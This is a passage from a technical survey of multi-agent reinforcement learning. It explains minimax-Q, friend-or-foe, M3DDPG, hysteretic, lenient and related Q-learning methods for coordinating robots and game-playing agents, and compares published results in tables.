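The maximum can also hide a risk that robot i creates for its peers. Suppose robot i follows j down a narrow corridor. If i moves directly behind j, j has to keep moving forward, because stopping or reversing would cause a collision. If i keeps its distance, j can also stop safely. The best case gives j −0.070 in both situations, so the peer signal doesn't discourage i from following too closely. Robot i can still learn the danger from its own collision penalties.

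Finally, the agent has to know its peers' reward rules. To find the maximum, robot i needs to know j's goal and the reward j would receive for moves that j didn't make. This is easy in a simulator where all robots have the same reward schedule, but agents built by different companies may not know one another's rewards. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* addresses this kind of gap by looking for policies from which no agent has a reason to deviate, even if the agents' model, including their model of the others' rewards, is partly wrong. An agent can also do without the rules by remembering the highest return it has seen for each action, which the next section covers.

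### Minimax-Q

The worst case has a longer history in games between opponents. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced minimax-Q for two players with opposite rewards. The agent keeps a Q-value for each combination of its own action a and the opponent's action o, and updates it by

Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [ r + γ V(s′) ]

V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σ π(a) × Q(s, a, o)

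V(s) is the highest average reward that the agent can guarantee itself in state s, whatever the opponent does. The maximum is taken over policies, not single actions, because a random choice can have a better worst case than any fixed one. In rock, paper, scissors, every action has a worst-case reward of −1, but a policy that plays each action a third of the time has a worst-case average reward of 0.

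The agent finds this policy by linear programming, a standard way to maximise a quantity under linear constraints. It looks for the largest number v for which some policy earns at least v on average against each of the opponent's actions.

Drift in the opponent's policy doesn't disrupt this update, because each Q-value is for a particular opponent action. Drift only changes which entries the agent updates most often. The agent computes the next state's value from its own table using the worst-case formula, not from the opponent's current behaviour. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the Q-values converge under the same conditions as in ordinary Q-learning, applied to combinations of both players' actions.

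These guarantees come with three drawbacks. The agent has to see the opponent's actions, so it is not an independent learner. It also has to solve a linear program at every step. Finally, it doesn't exploit weak opponents. Against someone who always plays rock, minimax-Q still plays each action a third of the time and breaks even, while ordinary Q-learning would learn to play paper and win every round.

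### The soccer test

Littman compared minimax-Q with ordinary Q-learning in a soccer game on a 4×5 grid. Each player moves one cell or stands still, and scores by carrying the ball into the opponent's goal. A player who tries to enter the other's cell loses the ball. Both methods trained for a million steps, once against a player that moved at random and once against another learner of the same kind.

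Each of the four resulting policies then played a hand-built opponent with simple rules for scoring and blocking. To measure the worst case, Littman also froze each policy and trained a new Q-learner, the challenger, to beat it.

| Policy | Games won against the hand-built player | Games won against its challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 53.7% | 37.5% |
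| Q-learning, trained against random play | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 76.3% | 0% |

All four policies won more than 99% of their games against a random player, so that test did not distinguish them. The Q-learner that did best against the hand-built player won 76.3% of those games but none against its challenger. Littman explains that Q-learning looks for deterministic policies, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. He attributes the 76.3% to luck, because the policy happened to have the right defence against the hand-built player.

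The game is fair, so minimax-Q should eventually win at least half of its games, even against the strongest challenger. After a million steps it won only 35.0% and 37.5%, so it had not yet found the optimal policy.

### Friends and foes

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, extended this approach beyond two opponents. The agent divides the others into friends and foes and keeps Q-values for joint actions. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the assumption behind the update, which is that the friends work together to maximise the agent's value and the foes work together to minimise it:

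Vᵢ(s) = max over the policies of i and its friends of min over the foes' actions of the expected Qᵢ(s, **a**)

If everyone is a friend, this reduces to the highest Q-value of any joint action, and the method is called Friend-Q. If the only other player is a foe, the method is minimax-Q, also known as Foe-Q.

The agent takes the labels as given, and a wrong label can lead it to act badly. At the junction with the squeeze, suppose i learns from the averaged peer reward. If i treats j as a friend, it squeezes and expects a score of 1. If j never learns to swerve, i receives −5 each time. Its Q-values for squeezing are correctly low when j doesn't swerve, but i keeps squeezing because the method assumes that j will swerve. If i treats j as a foe, it always yields, even if j is good at swerving.

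Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, state that Friend-Q's Q-values converge to the correct ones under the same conditions if all agents share one reward. But correct Q-values don't always lead to good play, because two joint actions may be equally good. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that in one-step games, the guarantee covers only cases with a single Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning one where no other outcome would help some players without hurting others. Friend-Q also didn't always find the best outcome in the paper's more complex environments.

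Bab and Brafman solved the problem of ties with a shared order over joint actions, so that all agents choose the same one. They tested Friend-Q with two to five players on a row of five cells, where each player had to reach its own goal and all received a large reward when everyone was in place. Even with ties resolved, Friend-Q quickly settled at a lower average reward than R-max, a method that assumes unfamiliar joint actions are highly rewarding and therefore tries them systematically. Friend-Q's reward did not improve over millions of rounds. Bab and Brafman attributed much of the difference between methods to exploration, which is less effective when agents explore independently.

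They found the opposite problem in Foe-Q, which tends to underestimate rewards while it is still learning. Their tests started all Q-values at 0, in games with rewards from 0 to 40. If an agent has not yet seen one of the opponent's possible replies to an action, the Q-value for that pair of actions is still 0, so the worst case makes the agent's action look bad. The agent then learns more about that action only through random exploration.

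### Worst-case training with neural networks

Minimax-Q needs a list of the opponent's possible actions, which is impossible to write out when actions are continuous, as with a car that can steer at any angle. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) adapts the worst case to continuous actions. Its method, M3DDPG, builds on MADDPG, in which each agent has its own policy and, during training, a critic that sees everyone's actions.

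M3DDPG trains each agent as if all the others were trying to lower its return. Finding the worst possible actions exactly would take too much computation, so the method approximates them in one step:

1. It starts from the actions that the other agents' policies choose, or from recorded ones.
2. It calculates in which direction a small change to each of those actions would lower the agent's estimated value the most.
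3. It moves the actions a small distance in that direction.
4. It trains the agent's critic and policy on these altered actions.

The designer sets the distance, and at zero the method is the same as MADDPG. A larger distance makes the agent more cautious but can destabilise training. Li, Wu and colleagues tried distances of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

Li, Wu and colleagues tested M3DDPG in four simulated tasks where cooperating agents face an adversary, such as a chase and an exchange of secret messages. When M3DDPG and MADDPG played against each other, the cooperating team scored highest in every task when it used M3DDPG and the adversary used MADDPG, and lowest with the methods swapped. They then froze the trained teams and trained a new adversary solely to lower the team's reward. The M3DDPG teams scored higher against it in all four tasks. Smaller changes to the teammates' actions also improved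 the policies, even though teammates were not trying to cause harm.

The small step may miss the true worst case. Suppose a peer at the junction always swerves sharply. A small change to its action still leaves it swerving, so the squeeze still looks good and the agent never trains on the case in which the peer drives straight on. Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and *ROMAX* (2021) adds that the one-step method gives only an upper bound on the worst-case value, so the true value may be lower.

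Later tests suggest this matters in practice. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) found that methods trained against approximate adversaries did well against those adversaries but failed against stronger ones trained to exploit them. The paper's own method, which uses no adversary in training, was more robust. One of the weaker methods earned high rewards during training, which the paper takes as a sign that that method's training adversaries were too weak.

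M3DDPG is still a standard point of comparison. *SAJA* (2025), which studies attacks on teams of agents, uses it as a defence, with a single critic for all agents and a step of 0.001. If the adversary is too strong, the agent may not learn the task at all. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trains a controller against an adversary, using an objective designed to limit the adversary's strength. This adversary represents outside disturbances and errors in the model rather than a peer with its own goals.

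### When caution helps and when it blocks cooperation

The worst case is the right standard if the other agent wants to lower the agent's reward, as in Littman's soccer game. It is also sensible with peers that keep making serious mistakes. If j swerves only 80% of the time because of a faulty sensor, squeezing scores −0.2 on average, and using the minimum correctly rules it out. Caution is particularly useful when one failure could destroy a robot, because later encounters could not make up for the loss.

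The worst case assumes behaviour that cooperative peers have no reason to show. In the climbing game, agent 2 could hurt agent 1 only by giving up reward itself. Two agents that prepare for this possibility end up at (c, c) with 5 each, and because neither ever plays a, neither finds out that the other would have cooperated.

Worst-case aggregation of the peer signal does not always have this effect. In the earlier Stag Hunt, where a shared stag is worth 4 to each player, a hare 3 and a failed stag hunt 0, a player that considers the worst case for its own reward hunts the hare. But the worst case for its peer is 3 if the player hunts the stag and 0 if it hunts the hare, so a worst-case peer signal favours the stag. With w = 0.5, an agent prefers the stag if its peer hunts it with a probability above:

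| Peer signal | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Best case | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.375 |
| Worst case | 0 |

Here the minimum encourages cooperation more than the maximum does, because an agent that hunts the stag protects its peer from hunting it alone. A worst-case peer signal discourages cooperation when the cooperative action exposes the peers to a loss, as the squeeze does.

The minimum would be little use on the warehouse grid. A robot next to a shelf can always drive into it, so its worst-case reward is −0.5 whatever its neighbours do. If obstacles fill 30% of the cells at random, about three cells in four have at least one next to them. In most places, the minimum would therefore give all of robot i's actions the same peer score.

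Designers don't have to choose one of the two extremes. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (2018) models environments that are friendly or hostile to different degrees. One formula with this property, common in work on risk, is

(1/β) × log Σ π₋ᵢ(**a**₋ᵢ | s) × exp[ β × Iᵢ(s, aᵢ, **a**₋ᵢ) ]

Large positive values of β bring it close to the maximum, and large negative values bring it close to the minimum. As β approaches 0 it becomes the average. If j swerves 90% of the time and goes otherwise, the scores at the junction are:

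| β | Squeeze | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Near 0 (average) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| −0.2 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| −1 | −2.72 | 0.04 |
| Very large, negative | −5 | 0 |

A small amount of caution is enough to rank yielding first. But all the scores between the extremes depend on the peers' probabilities, so they shift when the peers change their policies. Only the maximum and the minimum avoid this, because they don't depend on how likely each outcome is.

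Crandall and Goodrich (2010) designed M-Qubed, a learning algorithm that balances best-response learning with optimism and caution. They prove that it is secure in all repeated two-player games with one state, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as its worst-case guarantee. In experiments, it learned to cooperate with copies of itself in many of these games and did well in tournaments with 17 learning algorithms.

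### The worst case and the worst-off peer

A minimum over the peers' actions measures how badly things could go, while a minimum over the peers themselves measures how the worst-off peer does. The two can favour different actions. Suppose agent i has two peers and two options. Option A gives one peer 3 and the other −1, whatever they do. Option B gives both peers 1 if they react properly, which happens 95% of the time, and −2 otherwise.

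| Measure | Option A | Option B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over peers, worst case over their actions | 1 | −2 | A |
| Worst-off peer, average over their actions | −1 | 0.85 | B |

An agent that plans for the worst case chooses A, which always leaves the same peer with a loss, while an agent concerned for the worst-off peer chooses B and accepts a small risk for both peers.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) defines a worst-case reward and a fairness reward. In its basic setting, one agent acts first, and the others then act in the environment it leaves behind. The first agent does not know exactly how much the others can still achieve, so it has a set of possible value functions, each of which gives the future reward from any state the first agent might leave behind. The worst-case reward uses the lowest value that any of these functions gives.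 The fairness reward uses the lowest expected value among the other agents, following the maximin or "Rawlsian" measure of social welfare. The two rewards are the same if the set contains exactly one value function per agent and all agents have equal weight.

Using only the lowest peer reward in each step does not make the signal steadier. That reward still depends on the peers' actions, so it is noisy and drifts as they learn. To remove that dependence, a designer would also have to take the best or worst case over those actions.

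## Q-learning that gives more weight to good outcomes

An agent can estimate the best case for each of its actions without knowing its peers' reward rules, by remembering the best result that action has brought so far. The reward stays the same, whether it is a team reward or a mixture that includes the averaged peer reward, but the Q-value update changes. These methods give a low reward less weight than a high one, because a low reward may only mean that a peer made a mistake.

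### Distributed Q-learning

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, took this idea to its limit. In distributed Q-learning, each agent keeps the same kind of table as any independent learner but follows these rules:

1. It starts every value at the lowest possible total reward.
2. After each action, it computes the usual new estimate, r + γ max Q(s′, a′).
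3. If the new estimate is higher than the stored value, it replaces the stored value. Otherwise it changes nothing.
4. It keeps its current choice of action in a state until another action has a higher value. It then switches to the action with the highest value, choosing at random if several are equal.

The initial values matter because updates never lower them. If the lowest reward is −30 and γ = 0.9, the worst possible discounted total is −300, and an agent that starts with higher values may never correct them.

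The proof that this works assumes a shared reward and a deterministic game. It compares each stored value with the true best-case value, which is the total discounted reward an action leads to if the peers make the best reply and all agents act optimally afterwards. A stored value is never too high, because it starts at the lowest possible value and each update is the sum of a reward that some joint action actually produces and a discounted next-state value that isn't too high either. Values that are too low get corrected, because whenever the peers happen to make the best reply to an action, the error in that action's value falls to at most γ times the largest error in the table. Once this has happened for every action in every state, the largest error is at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, 44 such rounds reduce the largest error to less than 1% of its starting size.

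Drift in the peers' policies affects how soon the best reply turns up, but not the value that the agent ends up with. At the junction, where the distant peer k receives +5 or −5 at random, the highest averaged peer reward is 3 for yielding and 2.5 for pushing. If peer j goes half the time, each of these scores turns up in a quarter of the trials, so after 11 trials of an action the agent has a 96% chance of having seen that action's best score. Ranking the actions by their averages took about 200 trials of each. The noise from k doesn't change the ranking here because it raises the best score of both actions equally.

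Rule 4 deals with ties, such as the one between a and c in the penalty game. When both agents first play a together and receive 10, their values for a rise in the same round and both settle on a. If they later receive 10 for playing c together, the value of c only equals that of a, so neither agent switches. Without the rule, agents in *Hysteretic Q-Learning* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2007) reached a best joint action in 50.6% of runs, about the rate expected if each independently chose a or c at random. With the rule, agents succeeded in every run in the survey that Matignon and colleagues published in 2012.

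The rule relies on the shared reward, which makes the agents' values rise at the same time. If the mixing weight w leaves the agents with different rewards, one may switch while the other stays.

Another strength is that exploration can't damage what the agents have learned, so they can keep exploring at a constant rate without a carefully timed schedule. But they still have to try the best joint action once by chance. Suppose four agents each explore 5% of the time by choosing among three actions at random. If all four must change actions in the same round to reach a better joint action, they will find it about once in 13 million rounds.

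### When luck looks like merit

The proof does not hold if the rewards are random, because a lucky reward can then raise a stored value above the true one, and nothing lowers it again. In one version of the climbing game, the joint action (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of always 7. Once the agents have seen the 14, they value b at 14 and a at 11, so they settle on (b, b), which gives 7 on average.

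Rare but very high rewards make this worse. The highest reward seen for an action then tends to grow with the number of times the agents try it, so they favour whichever action they have tried most.

In their survey, Matignon and colleagues also tested distributed Q-learning in games with several states. In one game, agents choose between a safe path and a better path that requires matching actions. The agents learned to take the better path in all 200 runs, despite a penalty of 100 for a mismatch. When the safe path gave a reward of 14 or 0 instead of 7, they took the safe path in all 200 runs. In a pursuit task with two predators, where the prey moves at random and the predators sometimes slip, agents using distributed Q-learning made about 25 captures per trial, compared with about 40 for the best methods. They also received more penalties than agents using any other method, because they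 could not learn from penalties.

*Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Lauer and Riedmiller, 2004) addresses random games. According to the survey, each agent keeps a list of values for its actions, and all agents always pick the same position in their lists. Each position then stands for one joint action, so an agent can store an accurate average there without knowing the others' actions. The method has a convergence proof, but the lists grow with the number of joint actions, which independent learners are meant to avoid.

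### A smaller learning rate for bad news

Hysteretic Q-learning, which the 2007 paper introduced, is a compromise. An agent compares its new estimate with the stored value, as in ordinary Q-learning, and then uses one of two learning rates:

- If the new estimate is higher, the value moves up with learning rate α.
- If it is lower, the value moves down with a smaller learning rate β.

With β = α this is ordinary Q-learning, and with β = 0 the values never fall, as in distributed Q-learning. Matignon and colleagues mostly used α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. With those rates, the value settles, on average, where the upward and downward steps cancel. This point is a weighted average of the rewards, in which rewards above it count ten times as much as rewards below it.

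The 2007 paper reports that hysteretic learners succeeded in 99.5% of 3,000 runs of the climbing game and 99.8% of runs of the penalty game with k = −100. In a task where two robots hold the ends of a table and keep a rolling ball near its centre, hysteretic learners did as well as a central learner that controlled both robots, while distributed Q-learning improved very slowly. In a pursuit task, hysteretic learners matched the central learner with Q-tables a fifth of the size.

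The advantage of hysteretic Q-learning over plain Q-learning depends on the task. In a pursuit task with four predators that could see one another only roughly, the 2007 hysteretic learners reached 115 captures per 1,000 steps, while plain Q-learners had learned nothing useful after 10 million steps. In the 2012 survey, plain Q-learners improved faster than hysteretic ones in a similar task. One difference was that the 2007 version rewarded each predator individually, while the later version gave all four the same reward.

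### Weighing the best result by how often it recurs

Kapetanakis and Kudenko proposed in 2002 that an agent should consider how often an action brings its highest reward. Matignon and colleagues later developed this into recursive FMQ (frequency maximum Q-value). Each agent keeps three numbers for each action:

- Q, the ordinary running average of the rewards
- Qmax, the highest reward so far
- F, an estimate of how often the action brings Qmax

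When an action brings a new highest reward, F becomes 1. After that, F moves slightly towards 1 each time the reward equals Qmax and slightly towards 0 each time it is lower. The agent ranks its actions by

E = (1 − F) × Q + F × Qmax

and changes its choice only when another action has a higher E, as in distributed Q-learning.

The formula reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. Suppose that in the climbing game, (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. If both agents play b, Q is about 7 and F is about 0.5, so E is about 10.5. If both play a, F is close to 1 and E is close to 11, so a ranks slightly higher. If (b, b) gave 16 or 0 instead, E for b would be about 12, and the agents would rank b first even though its average reward is only 8.

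F changes more slowly than Q, typically with a learning rate of 0.01, so a peer's occasional exploration hardly affects it. Recursive FMQ works only in games with a single state.

### Scores in random games

The 2012 survey tested all three methods on three versions of the climbing game, with 500 runs each. In the third version, every joint action has two equally likely payoffs. For example, (a, a) pays 10 or 12, and a mismatch between a and b pays 5 or −65. The averages are the same as in the original game except in one cell. The table shows how often the agents ended up preferring (a, a):

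| Climbing game | Distributed Q-learning | Hysteretic Q-learning | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One random payoff | 7% | 82% | 100% |
| All payoffs random | Not tested | 0% | 58% |

The weighted average explains most of the hysteretic scores. If agent 2 chooses at random and β is a tenth of α, agent 1's values settle around these levels:

| Climbing game | a | b | c |
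|---|---|---|---|
| No random payoffs | 6.7 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| One random payoff | 6.7 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| All payoffs random | 7.0 | 8.3 | 9.2 |

Action a leads clearly in the first version and narrowly in the second, but comes last in the third. No ratio of β to α makes a rank first in the third version.

In the second version, avoiding the two faults requires opposite settings of β. For both agents to rank a first against a random peer in the original game, β has to be below about a seventh of α. But if both agents settle on b when its payoff is 14 or 0, any β below 27% of α puts b's value above 11. A hysteretic learner optimistic enough to overlook its peer's mistakes is therefore also optimistic enough to overrate a lucky payoff. The 82% probably reflects runs in which the agents settled on a before they could overrate b.

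The survey's larger penalty game tests the same methods with more agents. In the random version, the inferior action b pays 12 half the time, which is more than the 10 that a brings, though less on average:

| Agents | Distributed Q-learning | Hysteretic Q-learning | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| 4 | 0% | 14% | 92% |
| 5 | 0% | 56% | 94% |

Without random payoffs, distributed Q-learning succeeded in every run and the other two methods in at least 91%. Matignon and colleagues suggest that the hysteretic learners did badly in larger teams because the right β depends on how much the peers explore and is therefore hard to set. The researchers had to find the settings for each team size by trial and error, which may also be why five agents did better than four.

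### Tolerance that fades

Early in learning, the peers choose almost at random, so a low reward is weak evidence about the agent's own action. Later, the peers have mostly settled, and a low reward is more likely to reflect the game itself. Lenient learning, which Panait, Sullivan and Luke introduced in 2006, therefore ignores most low rewards at first and fewer as time goes on.

Wei and Luke published a version for games with several states, called LMRL2. The agent keeps a temperature T for each action in each state, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent takes the action. A good result always changes the Q-value. A bad result changes it only with probability

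1 − exp[ −1 / (θT) ]

where θ sets how long the tolerance lasts. With θ = 1, the agent accepts 2% of bad results at the start, 9% after 300 trials of the action, 33% after 600 and 84% after 900. By 1,200 trials it accepts practically all of them and has become an ordinary Q-learner.

In games with several states, each temperature also moves a tenth of the way towards the average temperature of the next state. Agents usually visit early states more often, so their temperatures would otherwise fall before the agents had learned what comes later.

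The temperature also controls exploration. The agent uses the softmax rule until the average temperature in a state falls below 2, and from then on always takes the action with the highest value. Wei and Luke found that this sudden stop helps, because agents that had already found the best joint action sometimes lost it when one of them explored after both had stopped being lenient.

Lenient learners depend heavily on their starting values. If an action's value starts above anything the action can earn, the agent treats every result as bad and ignores nearly all of them until its leniency fades. In the climbing game, the success rate dropped quickly when the starting values were above about 10.

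Wei and Luke compared seven methods on 12 games, with 10,000 runs per method and game, and tuned each method separately for each game. FMQ here is the original 2002 version, and SOoN (Swing between Optimistic or Neutral) extends the idea of FMQ to several states. The last row is a game in which the next state is random and averaging favours the wrong action:

| Game | Distributed | Hysteretic | FMQ | SOoN | Lenient |
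|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, one random payoff | 28% | 75% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Climbing, all payoffs random | 39% | 26% | 39% | 87% | 90% |
| Random next state | 23% | 27% | Not applicable | 52% | 73% |

All five methods solved the original climbing game in more than 99% of runs. In the game with random next states, plain Q-learning succeeded in 53% of runs, more than either the distributed or the hysteretic learners, so giving more weight to good outcomes can lower the success rate.

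Some scores differ from those in the 2012 survey because the settings differ. In the game with one random payoff, distributed Q-learning did best when the agents did not explore, probably because agents that explore eventually see the misleading payoff of 14. Wei and Luke also gave every method 15,000 rounds in these climbing games, at least three times as many as the survey.

Lenient learning was among the best methods in 11 of the 12 games, judged by whether the agents acted correctly along the route they took. The method's designers ran this comparison, but they needed to change at most one of its settings per game, while the other methods often required more changes. The lenient agents sometimes learned little beyond their own route. In a game with random rewards and tempting dead ends, they acted correctly in nearly every run but learned the best joint action for every state in only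 5% of runs, so an accident that pushed them off course could leave them without a good plan.

### Optimism in deep networks

The hysteretic rule is easy to apply to a neural network, which takes a smaller training step when the new estimate is below its current one. Leniency is harder to apply because a large task has too many states for a table of temperatures. Lyu and Amato (2020), in *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the lenient deep Q-network compresses each state into a short code and keeps temperatures for the codes. The agent also stores its current tolerance with each experience in its replay buffer, and the stored tolerance later determines whether a bad result may lower the value.

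Palmer and colleagues tested both kinds of network in a grid world based on the climbing game, in which two firefighters have to work together to put out a fire. In each episode, each agent makes one irreversible choice that determines the outcome. When the agents could see each other make this choice, both methods mostly learned good joint policies. When they couldn't, both methods settled on worse ones. A lenient learner trusts lucky rewards while it stays tolerant, and it goes back to averaging over its peer's mistakes once it stops.

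Their remedy, negative update intervals, works on whole episodes. For each kind of choice, the agent estimates the range of total rewards it gets when the pair coordinates, discards episodes outside this range, and takes an ordinary average of the rest. In the climbing game, a range for a that excludes −30 and 0 would leave it with an average of 11, while b would keep both the 14 and the 0 and average about 7. The agents consistently found the best joint policy in both layouts, with fixed and with random rewards. But Lyu and Amato point out that the method covers only two-player games, and that someone has to tell the agent which episodes belong to which kind of choice.

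Lyu and Amato's own method needs no such labels. Each agent learns the whole distribution of returns for an action instead of only the average. When a new result would lower its estimates, the agent checks how likely that result was under the current distribution and lowers them by less if it was unlikely. If an action has brought 14 and 0 about equally often, another 0 is unsurprising and counts fully. After a long run of 11s, a single −30 is surprising, so the agent treats it as a peer's exploration and largely ignores it. Agents can also prefer actions with high upper-end returns early in training and go back to comparing averages later, which doesn't distort the value estimates.

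In the experiments, these agents learned more reliably and from less data than hysteretic and lenient networks. The rule still assumes that rare bad outcomes come from peers' exploration and frequent ones from the game itself. It therefore misclassifies a real hazard that occurs once in a hundred trials as exploration, and the errors of a peer that errs in a third of all trials as part of the game.

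### Averaging first, then taking the maximum

Distributed Q-learning takes the maximum over everything that varies, including luck. Jiang and Lu (2023), in *Best Possible Q-Learning*, separate the two. While the peers keep to one fixed policy, all the remaining variation comes from the game, so the agent can average over it. It then takes the maximum over the averages for different peer policies:

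1. The agent picks one of the peer policies it has experienced and computes the average new estimate under that policy.
2. If this average is higher than the stored value, it replaces the stored value. Otherwise the stored value stays the same.

When the payoff is randomly 14 or 0, b averages 7 while the peer plays b, and a averages 11 while the peer plays a. The agent therefore ranks a first, no matter how often it has received 14.

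Jiang and Lu prove that the values converge to the true best-case values even in random games. Their proof resembles the one for distributed Q-learning but uses an average instead of a single result. The proof assumes that all agents share one reward and see the full state, that each agent's experience covers every way its peers could act, and that only one joint policy is best. If several are equally good, giving all agents the same tiny random bonus can break the tie.

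To collect the right experience, the agents keep their policies fixed during shared phases called epochs, as in the algorithms described earlier. In each epoch, every agent follows a randomly chosen policy in some of the states and stores what happens in a separate buffer. In the ideal case, the agents need one buffer per joint action, which is 256 for four agents with four actions each. Twenty warehouse robots with five moves each would need 95 trillion, the number that made joint-action learning impractical. Each agent's table stays small, but the agent needs about as much experience as a joint-action learner would.

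Jiang and Lu tested the method on 20 randomly generated games with four agents and 30 states. The method came close to the best possible result, while hysteretic Q-learners did no better than plain ones. The method did worse with buffers of 200 experiences, which made the averages too inaccurate, and with buffers of 10,000, which left the agents time for too few epochs.

The version with neural networks loses part of the guarantee. It keeps one buffer that mixes all the peers' past policies, and it lets values fall slowly, at a rate set by a weight λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, random errors in the network accumulate and the values become far too high. At λ = 1, the method is the same as plain Q-learning. The best setting ranged from 0.01 in a simple movement task to 0.85 in a StarCraft battle, so designers have to tune λ, much like β.

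In the movement task, three agents could earn about 100 by meeting at a central point or about 30 by staying in a much larger region around it. Plain Q-learners always ended with about 30. With λ = 0.01, the agents escaped this lower reward in more than half of the eight runs at every level of randomness, while the hysteretic learners did so in only one run overall.

Jiang and Lu describe their algorithm as the first fully decentralised one to converge to the best joint policy in random games. But Lauer and Riedmiller's list-based method from 2004 already had a proof for such games, as did the 2019 algorithm by Yongacoglu and colleagues, whose agents search for the best joint policy during shared phases. Jiang and Lu's algorithm learns values differently, which makes it easier to combine with neural networks.

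### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 work on risk-seeking, Zhang and colleagues also derived an update that each agent can compute alone. It averages exp(βr), as in the formula from the previous section, where β is the degree of optimism rather than a learning rate. For games with several states, they give the update for the case where the joint action fully determines the next state.

A random reward would mislead this agent too. With β = 1 and a peer that chooses at random, agent 1 scores action a at 9.9 in the climbing game. If (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability, it scores b at 12.2, because the exponential average treats a high payoff from luck the same as one from a cooperative peer.

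In recent proofs, "optimism" can also mean adding a bonus to the value of joint actions that the agent has rarely tried. *Decentralized Multi-Player Q-Learning in Episodic Markov Decision Processes with Information Asymmetry* (2026) uses a bonus that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. The values start at the highest possible total reward and come down, whereas in distributed Q-learning they start at the lowest and go up. The bonus keeps agents from giving up too early on a good joint action, but it doesn't make them disregard low rewards caused by other agents' mistakes. It also requires a separate value for each joint action, which an independent learner doesn't have.

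Several problems remain. Jiang and colleagues noted in 2024 that most convergence results don't address how much experience the agents need, and that existing proofs assume agents see the full state. They also listed as an open question how agents can coordinate on one of several equally good joint policies without communication or rules agreed in advance. In October 2026, *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* still starts from the question of which game structures allow agents with only local information to reach an equilibrium.

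### One reward, two explanations

Suppose an agent has tried one action many times and received 14 about half the time and 0 otherwise, in no particular order, while another action always gives 11. The first action's reward might be a coin flip that no peer can influence, in which case the action is worth 7 on average and the agent should choose the other one. Or the reward might be 14 whenever the peer plays the matching action and 0 whenever it doesn't, with the peer still choosing at random. In that case, if the peer is learning too, the two of them could earn 14 every time.

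The agent sees the same rewards in both games, so no rule for weighting those rewards can be right in both. For this reason, Lyu and Amato describe randomness in the environment and changes in the peers' policies as "traditionally indistinguishable".

To tell the two games apart, the agent needs to see how its rewards change when the peer's behaviour does. If the peer keeps the same action for a while, the payoff in the second game stays at 14 or at 0, while in the first game it keeps varying. The epochs in best possible Q-learning provide this evidence, but only because the agents agree on them in advance. Without such an agreement, the agent can wait to see whether low rewards become rarer as its peer learns. If the peer errs half the time because of a faulty sensor, low rewards will never become rarer, and 7 is then the correct value in the second game as well.

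## When peer rewards help in spite of the noise

Averaged peer rewards are noisy, and the noise slows learning, although small teams often learn well in spite of it. The remedies so far are meant to remove the variation caused by peers, on the assumption that a less noisy signal would serve the same purpose. Whether it does depends on what the signal measures. Peer rewards change which actions give the agent the highest reward, and a signal built only from the agent's own reward can't do that, however little noise it has.

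If agent i learns only from its own reward in the version of the junction where pushing saves it a delay worth 0.3, and it picks each action half the time, a counterfactual baseline gives pushing a score of 0.15 and yielding −0.15. Every update then favours pushing, so i takes less time to learn to push. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about learning methods with such baselines, which still optimise only each agent's own return. That return is the wrong target in a social dilemma, where each agent can gain by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate.

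A difference reward computed from the peers' rewards would work, because it still reflects their interests. But it needs an estimate of what the peers would have received if the agent had acted differently. Without that estimate, the designer has to choose between a noisy peer reward and no peer reward.

### Prosocial agents in Stag Hunts

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, study agents that add a partner's reward to their own with weight w. They call such agents prosocial. In their general Stag Hunt, two hunters each get h, a lone hunter gets g, a player who forages while the other hunts gets c, and two foragers each get m, with h > c ≥ m > g. Each agent holds a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, takes the better action given that belief, and adjusts the belief after seeing what the partner did.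 A selfish agent hunts if its belief is above

(m − g) / [(m − g) + (h − c)]

Their experiments used h = 2 and c = m = 1, and varied g. If g is −8, a selfish agent hunts only when it is more than 90% sure of its partner. As in the earlier Stag Hunt, the mixed reward multiplies the threshold by 1 − w, which makes it 0.45 at w = 0.5. If the starting beliefs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the thresholds give these chances:

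| Agents with w = 0.5 | Both hunt from the start | Both forage from the start | Only one hunts at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 81% | 18% |
| One | 5.5% | 40.5% | 54% |
| Both | 30% | 20% | 50% |

In the last column, the hunter becomes less confident while the forager becomes more confident, and the outcome depends on whose belief crosses its threshold first.

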